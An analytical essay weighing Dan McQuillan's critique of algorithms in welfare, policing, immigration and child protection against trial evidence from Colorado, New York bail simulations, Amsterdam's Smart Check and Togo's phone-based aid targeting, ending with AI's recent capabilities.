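Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, draws on the Dutch experience to argue that people often wrongly blame AI for the problems of welfare surveillance. Zajko (2026) expects the coming difficulties to be "historically familiar" more than technologically new. McQuillan would agree about the history, since he calls AI an intensification of bureaucracy, but the two differ over what to blame. The childcare scandal partly supports both views. The model helped officials choose the victims unfairly, but the victims were ruined by the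 repayment rule, which would have ruined anyone the officials chose.

### How much the simple systems prove

McQuillan anticipates this difficulty in the introduction to *Resisting AI*, where he says he includes some precursor systems, which don't use machine learning, so that people can interrupt dangerous tendencies early. Robodebt fits that description. It would also count as AI under the broad definition in *The Automated Welfare State*, a legal study that treats automated decision-making as a subset of AI and the most common kind in social services.

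McQuillan has not always been so careful. HOLO's *Dan McQuillan Refutes AI as Algorithmic Thatcherism* (2023) quotes him as saying that cases "from Australia to the Netherlands" prove the harm of "unleashing machine learning in welfare systems". This is partly right about the Netherlands but wrong about Australia's Robodebt, which estimated fortnightly income by dividing annual income by 26 and did not use machine learning.

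McQuillan could make better use of Robodebt by arguing that a large neural network would have left claimants with much less evidence of error. Anyone with a calculator could show what was wrong with Robodebt, and the government still kept it going for more than four years.

Austria's scoring of job seekers is closer to McQuillan's model of rationing. The public employment service, the AMS, estimated each person's chance of finding work with a statistical model, logistic regression. It planned to concentrate its expensive training on people with middling chances and send those with the poorest to cheaper support. Its published formula deducted points for being a woman, being over 50 and having a health impairment, so McQuillan had good reason to call it discriminatory. However, he wrote in 2020 as if the AMS were already using the scores to decide who got help. The AMS had tested the model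 but not yet introduced it nationally, as planned, when the data protection authority prohibited it in August 2020. A court overturned the prohibition that December, and in 2023 Austria's highest administrative court sent the case back for another hearing.

### Policing in Chicago and Los Angeles

In 2015 McQuillan cited the Chicago police "heat list" of 420 people likely to be involved in a shooting. A commander visited people on it to warn them personally. The first version relied on a fairly simple count of how many of a person's associates, identified from arrest records, had been murdered. Later versions used more complex statistical models. A federal grant paid for the pilot, so austerity does not explain it.

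In *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016), Jessica Saunders and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared the 426 people on the 2013 pilot's list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for one. Officers had received little guidance on how to help anyone, and the researchers thought officers had probably used the list to find suspects. This supports McQuillan's concern about preemption, because a programme meant partly to protect people mainly brought them more police attention. The police retired the programme in November 2019. Two months later the city's inspector general called the scores unreliable and objected that they were based partly on arrests that had not led to convictions.

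In his 2022 article, McQuillan discusses ShotSpotter, a network of street microphones with software that picks out possible gunshots. A human analyst reviews the sound before police go to the scene. McQuillan argues that officers arrive expecting an armed person, and he connects this to the death of 13-year-old Adam Toledo, whom a Chicago officer shot in March 2021 while the boy was complying with instructions.

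In that case the alert was correct. Surveillance video showed a man beside Toledo firing at a passing car. An officer responding to the alert chased Toledo down an alley and ordered him to stop and show his hands. Toledo dropped a gun behind a fence and turned with his hands empty, and the officer shot him less than a second later. The officer was there because of the alert, but he made the decision to fire. Prosecutors declined to charge him. McQuillan doesn't mention the real gunfire or Toledo's gun. Both weaken the case as an example of "predictive suspicion", since the system was reporting shots that had already been fired.

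Chicago's inspector general provided better evidence for his point later in 2021. Police found evidence of a gun crime after only 9.1% of about 50,000 alerts over 17 months. Officers very often rushed to a supposed shooting and found no such evidence, although some of those alerts may have been correct, since a real shot may leave no trace. The inspector general also found that some officers treated a neighbourhood's frequent alerts as part of their reason for stopping or searching people there. Chicago switched the system off in September 2024 after its mayor declined to keep it, but other cities still use it.

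PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, predicted where crimes would happen, using a statistical model similar to those used for earthquake aftershocks. Los Angeles dropped it in 2020, and the police chief said the reason was the pandemic's strain on his budget. In 2023 The Markup, a news organisation, checked 23,631 of the company's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime. The company closed at the end of that year, and the maker of ShotSpotter took over some of its staff and technology.

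### Visas and opioid scores

McQuillan says little about algorithms at borders. *Predicted benefits, proven harms* (McQuillan, 2023) lists "the immigration visa system" among the places where he says AI removes rights without due process, but gives no example. He could have cited the British Home Office's "streaming tool", which from 2015 rated visa applicants green, amber or red, partly by nationality. Red applicants faced more scrutiny and were more likely to be refused. According to the campaigners who challenged the tool, refusals then helped to keep a nationality on the high-risk list, the kind of feedback McQuillan describes in criminal justice. The available evidence points more to a scoring system with fixed rules than to a model that learned.

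The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal group Foxglove sued, and the Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before the hearing. It did not admit discrimination, but it promised a redesign. The claimants achieved their aim, but no court established how many people had been unfairly refused visas.

In health care, McQuillan's main example is NarxCare, which uses machine learning to calculate an overdose risk score for American patients from their prescription records. Its method is a commercial secret. McQuillan reports that it counted medicines for sick pets as their owners', and that hospitals and doctors denied painkillers to patients who needed them, though he gives no numbers. He adds that past sexual abuse has been used to predict addiction. The best-known example is the Opioid Risk Tool, a one-page questionnaire that a doctor could fill in by hand. Its original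 version gave women three points for childhood sexual abuse and men none.

### Whether the law restrained them

By 2020, legal action had ended SyRI and the visa tool and forced the Australian government to concede over Robodebt. A regulator had also held up the Austrian system before its national launch. McQuillan's claim that such algorithms escape legal control is therefore wrong as a general statement.

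McQuillan could fairly reply that the law was slow. Robodebt's victims will have waited up to eleven years for full compensation, and those who died will not receive it. The early tribunal rulings especially support his argument, because the agency lost repeatedly and carried on with the scheme. Dutch judges were also part of the problem for a long time, since the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayment rule until October 2019. In the American policing cases, money and politics did more than any court.

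Success also depended on an organisation's support. Legal aid lawyers represented Amato, and privacy groups and a trade union federation challenged SyRI in court. A claimant who faced a letter and a deadline alone was much closer to the position McQuillan describes. But this is an argument for legal aid, published tribunal decisions and a duty on agencies to apply those decisions to everyone, which he cannot easily make while maintaining that law is useless.

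### DOGE and the veterans' contracts

In 2025 McQuillan cited a case that clearly used machine learning as part of an openly declared programme of cuts. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was a cost-cutting body that President Trump set up under the businessman Elon Musk. *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover* describes how DOGE staff had 30 days to review 76,000 contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, and used a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots). The tool, which was ready on the second day, had written instructions to mark contracts as "munchable", meaning candidates for cancellation, if they concerned diversity programmes, and to spare those that directly supported patient care.

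Reporting by ProPublica, the investigative news organisation that published the instructions in June 2025, supports the main points. It also describes errors that would have strengthened his case. The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and the model valued more than 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The model marked over 2,000 contracts as "munchable". ProPublica confirmed that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of these, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in developing cancer treatments.

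McQuillan leaves out the human review. The engineer who wrote the tool, Sahil Lavingia, told ProPublica that people checked its results and that nobody should simply do what his code recommended. The reporting does not show how carefully they checked, so it is unclear how many contracts the department cancelled because of the model.

DOGE had ceased to exist as a central body by November 2025, according to the head of the government's personnel office. Its tool had sorted contracts rather than patients, so any harm to veterans would have come indirectly, through services their hospitals lost. The White House ordered the cuts, but the model allowed DOGE to act as though someone had properly read 76,000 contracts in 30 days, which nobody could have done.

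## 2023 to 2026: the case for algorithms in public services, and his answer

In February 2023 McQuillan urged critics of AI not to balance their criticism by mentioning its potential for good. He wrote on his blog that the social benefits were "still speculative while the harms have been empirically demonstrated". HOLO's *It's Not Time to Chat with AI, But to Resist it* (2023) reproduced the line, and McQuillan repeated the claim that June in *Predicted benefits, proven harms*.

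McQuillan was right about the harms, although some of them came from systems that did not use machine learning. He was already wrong about the benefits, since Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) had reported eleven months earlier, in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, that a model was helping Togo's government get emergency cash to poor people. Randomised trials have since compared the same office with and without a model, a comparison missing from McQuillan's own cases.

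### What the defenders argue

Defenders of algorithms start from the faults of human officials. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that human discrimination is hard to prove because officials may hide their motives or not know them. With a model, an investigator can inspect the training data, see what the designers told it to predict, and run it again with one detail of a case changed. For this to work, the four add, the law must require agencies to keep the records and hand them over.

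Agencies don't always check their models for bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, that it had never run code to test whether its welfare-fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai argue in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022) that an agency should compare a model with the officials now doing the job, who get tired, forget things and have prejudices, rather than with an ideal official. Erin Dalton, an official in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses risk scores in child protection, told StateScoop that gut feeling isn't a very good way to make these decisions. The American think tank FREOPP (2026) makes a similar case, describing child-protection staff with partial records, little time and an overwhelming number of cases. McQuillan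 would ask why there are so few staff, which the comparison between a model and a tired official leaves out.

The defenders also argue that better predictions should let an agency prevent more harm at the same cost, and that the tools used to look for fraudsters should also be able to find people who need help.

### Simulated bail decisions in New York

The best-known evidence on preventing harm is a simulation. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013. State law required judges to consider the risk that a defendant would miss a court date when deciding whom to release before trial. Judges released nearly half of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

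The researchers estimated that if the model had chosen the same number of people to jail, missed court dates would have fallen by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed dates.

Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers checked the result by comparing judges who saw similar defendants but differed in leniency. They used the model to select additional defendants to jail from among those whom lenient judges had released, until the jailing rate matched that of the stricter judges. The model still did better than the stricter judges.

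No judge used this model, so it was fair to call its benefits "speculative". Kentucky did require its judges to consult a simpler risk score in 2011, but Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that releases rose only slightly and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits.

### Risk scores in child protection

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a score that social workers did use, in a large Colorado county. Each weekday, teams of about five people read reports of possible abuse or neglect and chose to investigate about 30% of the families. A model scored each child from 1 to 20 on how likely the agency was to place the child in foster care within two years. The model relied mostly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not use race or the new allegation.

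In a trial covering 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022, the county let its teams see the scores for some randomly chosen families and hid them for the rest. Grimon and Mills then followed the children through the state's hospital records. Where teams could see the scores, hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower, although the teams investigated no more families overall. An index of six hospital measures that can indicate maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower. The p-value was 0.046, so if the scores had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in twenty. This is decent evidence of a benefit, but a second trial could easily find a smaller one.

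Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also halved, but these estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance, and only about 4% of the children were Black. Teams that saw the scores did investigate significantly fewer low-scoring Black children.

McQuillan argues in *Predicted benefits, proven harms* that statistics cannot simply be applied to individuals. The Colorado score illustrates his point, since even a child with the maximum score had only a 48% chance of removal. The teams seem to have dealt with this by treating the score as one piece of information, and Grimon and Mills estimate that following it automatically would have produced worse decisions. But the teams had to choose which families to visit, and they appear to have chosen better with the score than without it.

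The trial does little to address his complaint about secrecy. Workers were not told why a score was high, and families the agency decided not to investigate often never learned that anyone had reported them, as also happened without the model. The study belongs to a research programme led by the tool's main developer, so independent trials are important.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors saw a score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them. Reports of later maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial gaps widened. The fall is encouraging, but removing children from home may by itself reduce later reports about their parents. Removal is also one of the most severe things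 a government can do to a family, so the extra placements are a benefit only if the children needed them.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair fraud detector

Amsterdam wanted a model that would pick out welfare applications for investigation without the discrimination of earlier Dutch systems. Its model, Smart Check, used 15 pieces of data about each application, and an employee checked every case it flagged, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register. The city consulted experts, tested for bias and asked for comments from people the system would affect. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported in a 2025 investigation that the city had followed more or less every recommendation for ethical AI.

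The first tests showed bias, so the city revised the model. Some biases remained in a pilot on real applications from April to July 2023, including one against women. The city then scrapped the system, as the Rainforest Journalism Fund notes in its summary of the investigation.

Smart Check supports the defenders' claim that people can audit a model, since Amsterdam found the bias by testing and stopped before a national scandal developed. But the city had followed the defenders' advice for years and still could not make the model fair enough to use.

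Benefit claimants may not want such a model even with safeguards. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which claimants largely rejected AI in welfare decisions, and a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly.

### Why a fairer ranking does not answer him

McQuillan would have objected to Smart Check even if it had passed every test. A fair fraud model wrongly flags men and women at the same rate, but the office still treats applicants as suspects. A fair model for allocating 2,000 training places still leaves out everyone below the threshold. In *Public policymaking* he writes that AI offers "classification, ranking and exclusion" instead of different arrangements of power. Removing bias from the ranking does not address his objection, which is to the shortage and to the people who decided on it.

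His objection is stronger for benefits than for punishments. With a fixed number of training places, a better ranking can only change who gets them. But a city doesn't have to fill its jails, so if the New York simulation is right, a better ranking could let thousands of people go home before trial and reduce the total harm. The city could also use the same model to jail as many people as before and have fewer missed court dates. The choice between these uses is political, and McQuillan is right that improving the model's accuracy doesn't settle it.

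### Emergency cash in Togo

Togo is the hardest case for McQuillan, because its government used machine learning to rank people for scarce aid in a crisis, and many poor people benefited. The government launched a cash programme called Novissi in April 2020, when pandemic lockdowns stopped many people from working. It later wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest cantons (small districts), but it had no register of household incomes and could afford to pay only 29% of the people there.

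Aiken and colleagues used satellite images to estimate which districts were poorest. They then surveyed phone users about their living conditions, matched the answers to records of how those people used their phones, and trained a model to predict poverty for every subscriber. They used the survey to check how many of the poorest 29% each method would reach. Of every 1,000 people in that group, the model would reach about 470. Paying people in the poorest prefectures, which are larger districts, would reach 390, paying people in the poorest cantons would reach 330, and a lottery would reach about 300.

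The model missed 53% of the people it was meant to find. It would have done worse than a complete and current household register, had Togo had one. Many people were never assessed by the model because they had no phone or had not heard of the programme. Only about 40% of eligible people tried to register, and more than a quarter of attempts failed.

Why not pay everyone? The budget was US$4 million and 154,238 people had registered, so an equal share would have been about $26 each. Aiken and colleagues compared the options with a standard formula for the benefit a person gets from consuming an amount c:

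u(c) = c^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ).

The number ρ sets how quickly extra money loses value as a person gets richer. If ρ is 2, a small extra payment is worth four times as much to someone living on $1 a day as to someone living on $2. By this measure, every targeting method tested could do more good than equal payments, provided the government chose the right number of recipients.

In a randomised trial, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (*Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, 2023) found that the cash improved recipients' reported food security and mental health. Similar phone data had predicted who was poor, but the researchers could not use phone data to measure these gains and had to ask people instead, much as McQuillan would have advised.

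Later projects have copied the approach. A 2025 pilot in Mzuzu, Malawi, cut the time to deliver aid from nine months to three and a half and lowered operating costs by 40%, according to J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data*. J-PAL, a research network whose affiliates helped design the Togo system, also says household surveys tend to be more accurate for small programmes. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) notes that the gains from more flexible machine learning are often modest and vary between settings.

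Ranking people also uses money that could go to them. In the Ethiopian example from *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), a survey to estimate one household's poverty costs about $13 and a cash transfer is $100. Surveying 100 more households therefore costs about as much as 13 transfers.

McQuillan could reply that $4 million was a miserable sum, that the model made its distribution look scientific, and that a woman it rejected could hardly argue with a score built from her phone calls. These points are fair, but refusing the model would not have produced a larger budget, and the realistic alternatives would have missed more of the poorest people. The defenders also have a difficulty, because the model is their best example of AI finding people in need and it left out most of those people.

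### The British plan and "Thatcherism in computational form"

Britain's Labour government made its case for AI in the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, endorsed the plan's 50 recommendations. The government hoped AI would grow the economy and let public services do more with the same money. It promised to increase the country's computing capacity twentyfold, create "AI Growth Zones" with easier planning rules and access to power, and build a National Data Library.

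Jonathan Ashworth, who ran Labour Together, a think tank close to the Labour Party, set out the supporters' case in its paper *AI can transform the UK*. He cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add up to 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth. He also argued that AI could detect disease earlier and leave doctors and nurses more time for care, provided the government shared the benefits fairly.

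In November 2023, McQuillan had already called AI "Thatcherism in computational form", after Margaret Thatcher, the Conservative prime minister who privatised state industries and weakened the trade unions in the 1980s. Belshaw's *A vector for deciding who is disposable* reproduces the longer passage, in which McQuillan says the aim is to fill gaps in schools and hospitals with AI instead of the staff they need.

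McQuillan (2025) applied this argument to Labour in *Labour's AI Action Plan*, published the day after the plan appeared. He calls installing AI while hospital buildings decay and posts stay empty "structural violence", meaning harm that institutions do by keeping people from what they need. He argues that because only the largest companies can build the most powerful models, a service that depends on those models has been privatised "by the backdoor". He also expects that a government that wants everyone in work will use AI to separate deserving claimants from undeserving ones, and that the far right will benefit from the anger when services fail to improve.

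His point about control is strong for large language models, which a ministry usually rents, but weak for the kind of risk score that most of his welfare cases involve. The Colorado model was a form of regression that ran on the state's own servers. His account of how governments abandon bad systems is also unreliable. He credits a grassroots campaign and an eventual public inquiry with stopping Robodebt, but leaves out the court case.

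Nathan Critch and Darcy Luke's *What do we Know About Labour's AI Policy, and will it Work?* provides better evidence for McQuillan's link between AI and austerity, although it mainly examines whether the plan is practical. It reports that the government is relying heavily on savings from AI to keep spending within its fiscal rules. If ministers have already counted on those savings, departments may have to cut staff even where the software works less well than expected.

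### From AI as a cause to AI as a symptom

McQuillan's alternative is "decomputing". In *Public policymaking* he defines it as depending less on large-scale computing, involving affected communities in decisions as much as possible, and recognising that calculation cannot replace judgement. It begins with refusing new data centres. He wants workers' and people's councils to question each proposed use of AI and develop other technologies. In *A Just Transition Means Resisting AI* he gives the example of workers at Lucas Aerospace, a British arms supplier, who planned in the 1970s to make kidney dialysis machines and wind turbines instead.

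In his recent papers, McQuillan blames AI itself less. *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* (2026) treats it as "diagnostic" of wider changes, and *Beyond AI* (September 2026) calls it diagnostic of "deeper contradictions". He now places decomputing within degrowth, a movement that rejects economic growth as society's main goal.

This change brings him closer to the reviewers who thought the real problem was an older structure of power. It also weakens some of the evidence against him, because a risk score that keeps children out of hospital does not refute a theory about a whole economic order. But if AI is a symptom, getting rid of it would leave the cause in place. McQuillan answers that people who refuse AI can start building alternatives, such as energy cooperatives and mutual aid.

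Western University (2026), which hosted one of McQuillan's talks, describes his aim as "care without categorisations". That aim is attractive, but the Colorado teams could not visit every family, and Togo could not give everyone a useful sum. A people's council with the same resources would also have to choose whom to help. It might choose more openly, and it could demand a larger budget, but until it got one it would still be putting people into categories.

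### If AI works

McQuillan argues that AI understands nothing and cannot deliver what its promoters promise, and that it moves money and power away from ordinary people. AI's recent progress affects these two arguments very differently.

In February 2023, McQuillan (2023) called ChatGPT a "bullshit generator" engaged in a computational guessing game. Later, in *A Just Transition Means Resisting AI*, he described what AI produces as "fake knowledge, even when it seems to get it right". *Beyond AI* still describes AI as "unable to deliver on its promises".

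On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it with computer checks, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody can sensibly call this proof fake knowledge. Whether Claude understands it is still debatable, but McQuillan can no longer infer from a lack of understanding that AI will fail at difficult intellectual work.

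A mathematical proof doesn't show that AI can run a benefits office, where the records are often wrong and people disagree about the goal. But the Colorado score seems to have helped, even though it was a simple statistical model with no understanding of children, so whether AI understands anything isn't a good guide to whether it will be useful in public services.

McQuillan's argument about money and power does not depend on AI working badly. He partly recognised this in a passage quoted in Stein's *Shock and awe*, where he says the issue is "not only that AI doesn't work as advertised". Suppose a model can do half the work of a benefits office. The ministry could keep all the staff and give each claimant twice as much time, or it could dismiss half the staff. McQuillan used to argue that managers would use "shoddy emulations" of human work as an excuse for cutting jobs. With a capable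 model they would not need an excuse, and the few companies that own such models would have more to sell.

Better AI weakens McQuillan's prediction that the far right will profit from failing services, since some services may improve. He also still has to show that governments keep the savings instead of spending them on claimants. The trials cannot show whether they do, because in Colorado the number of investigations stayed about the same, and in Togo the researchers worked within a budget that others had set.
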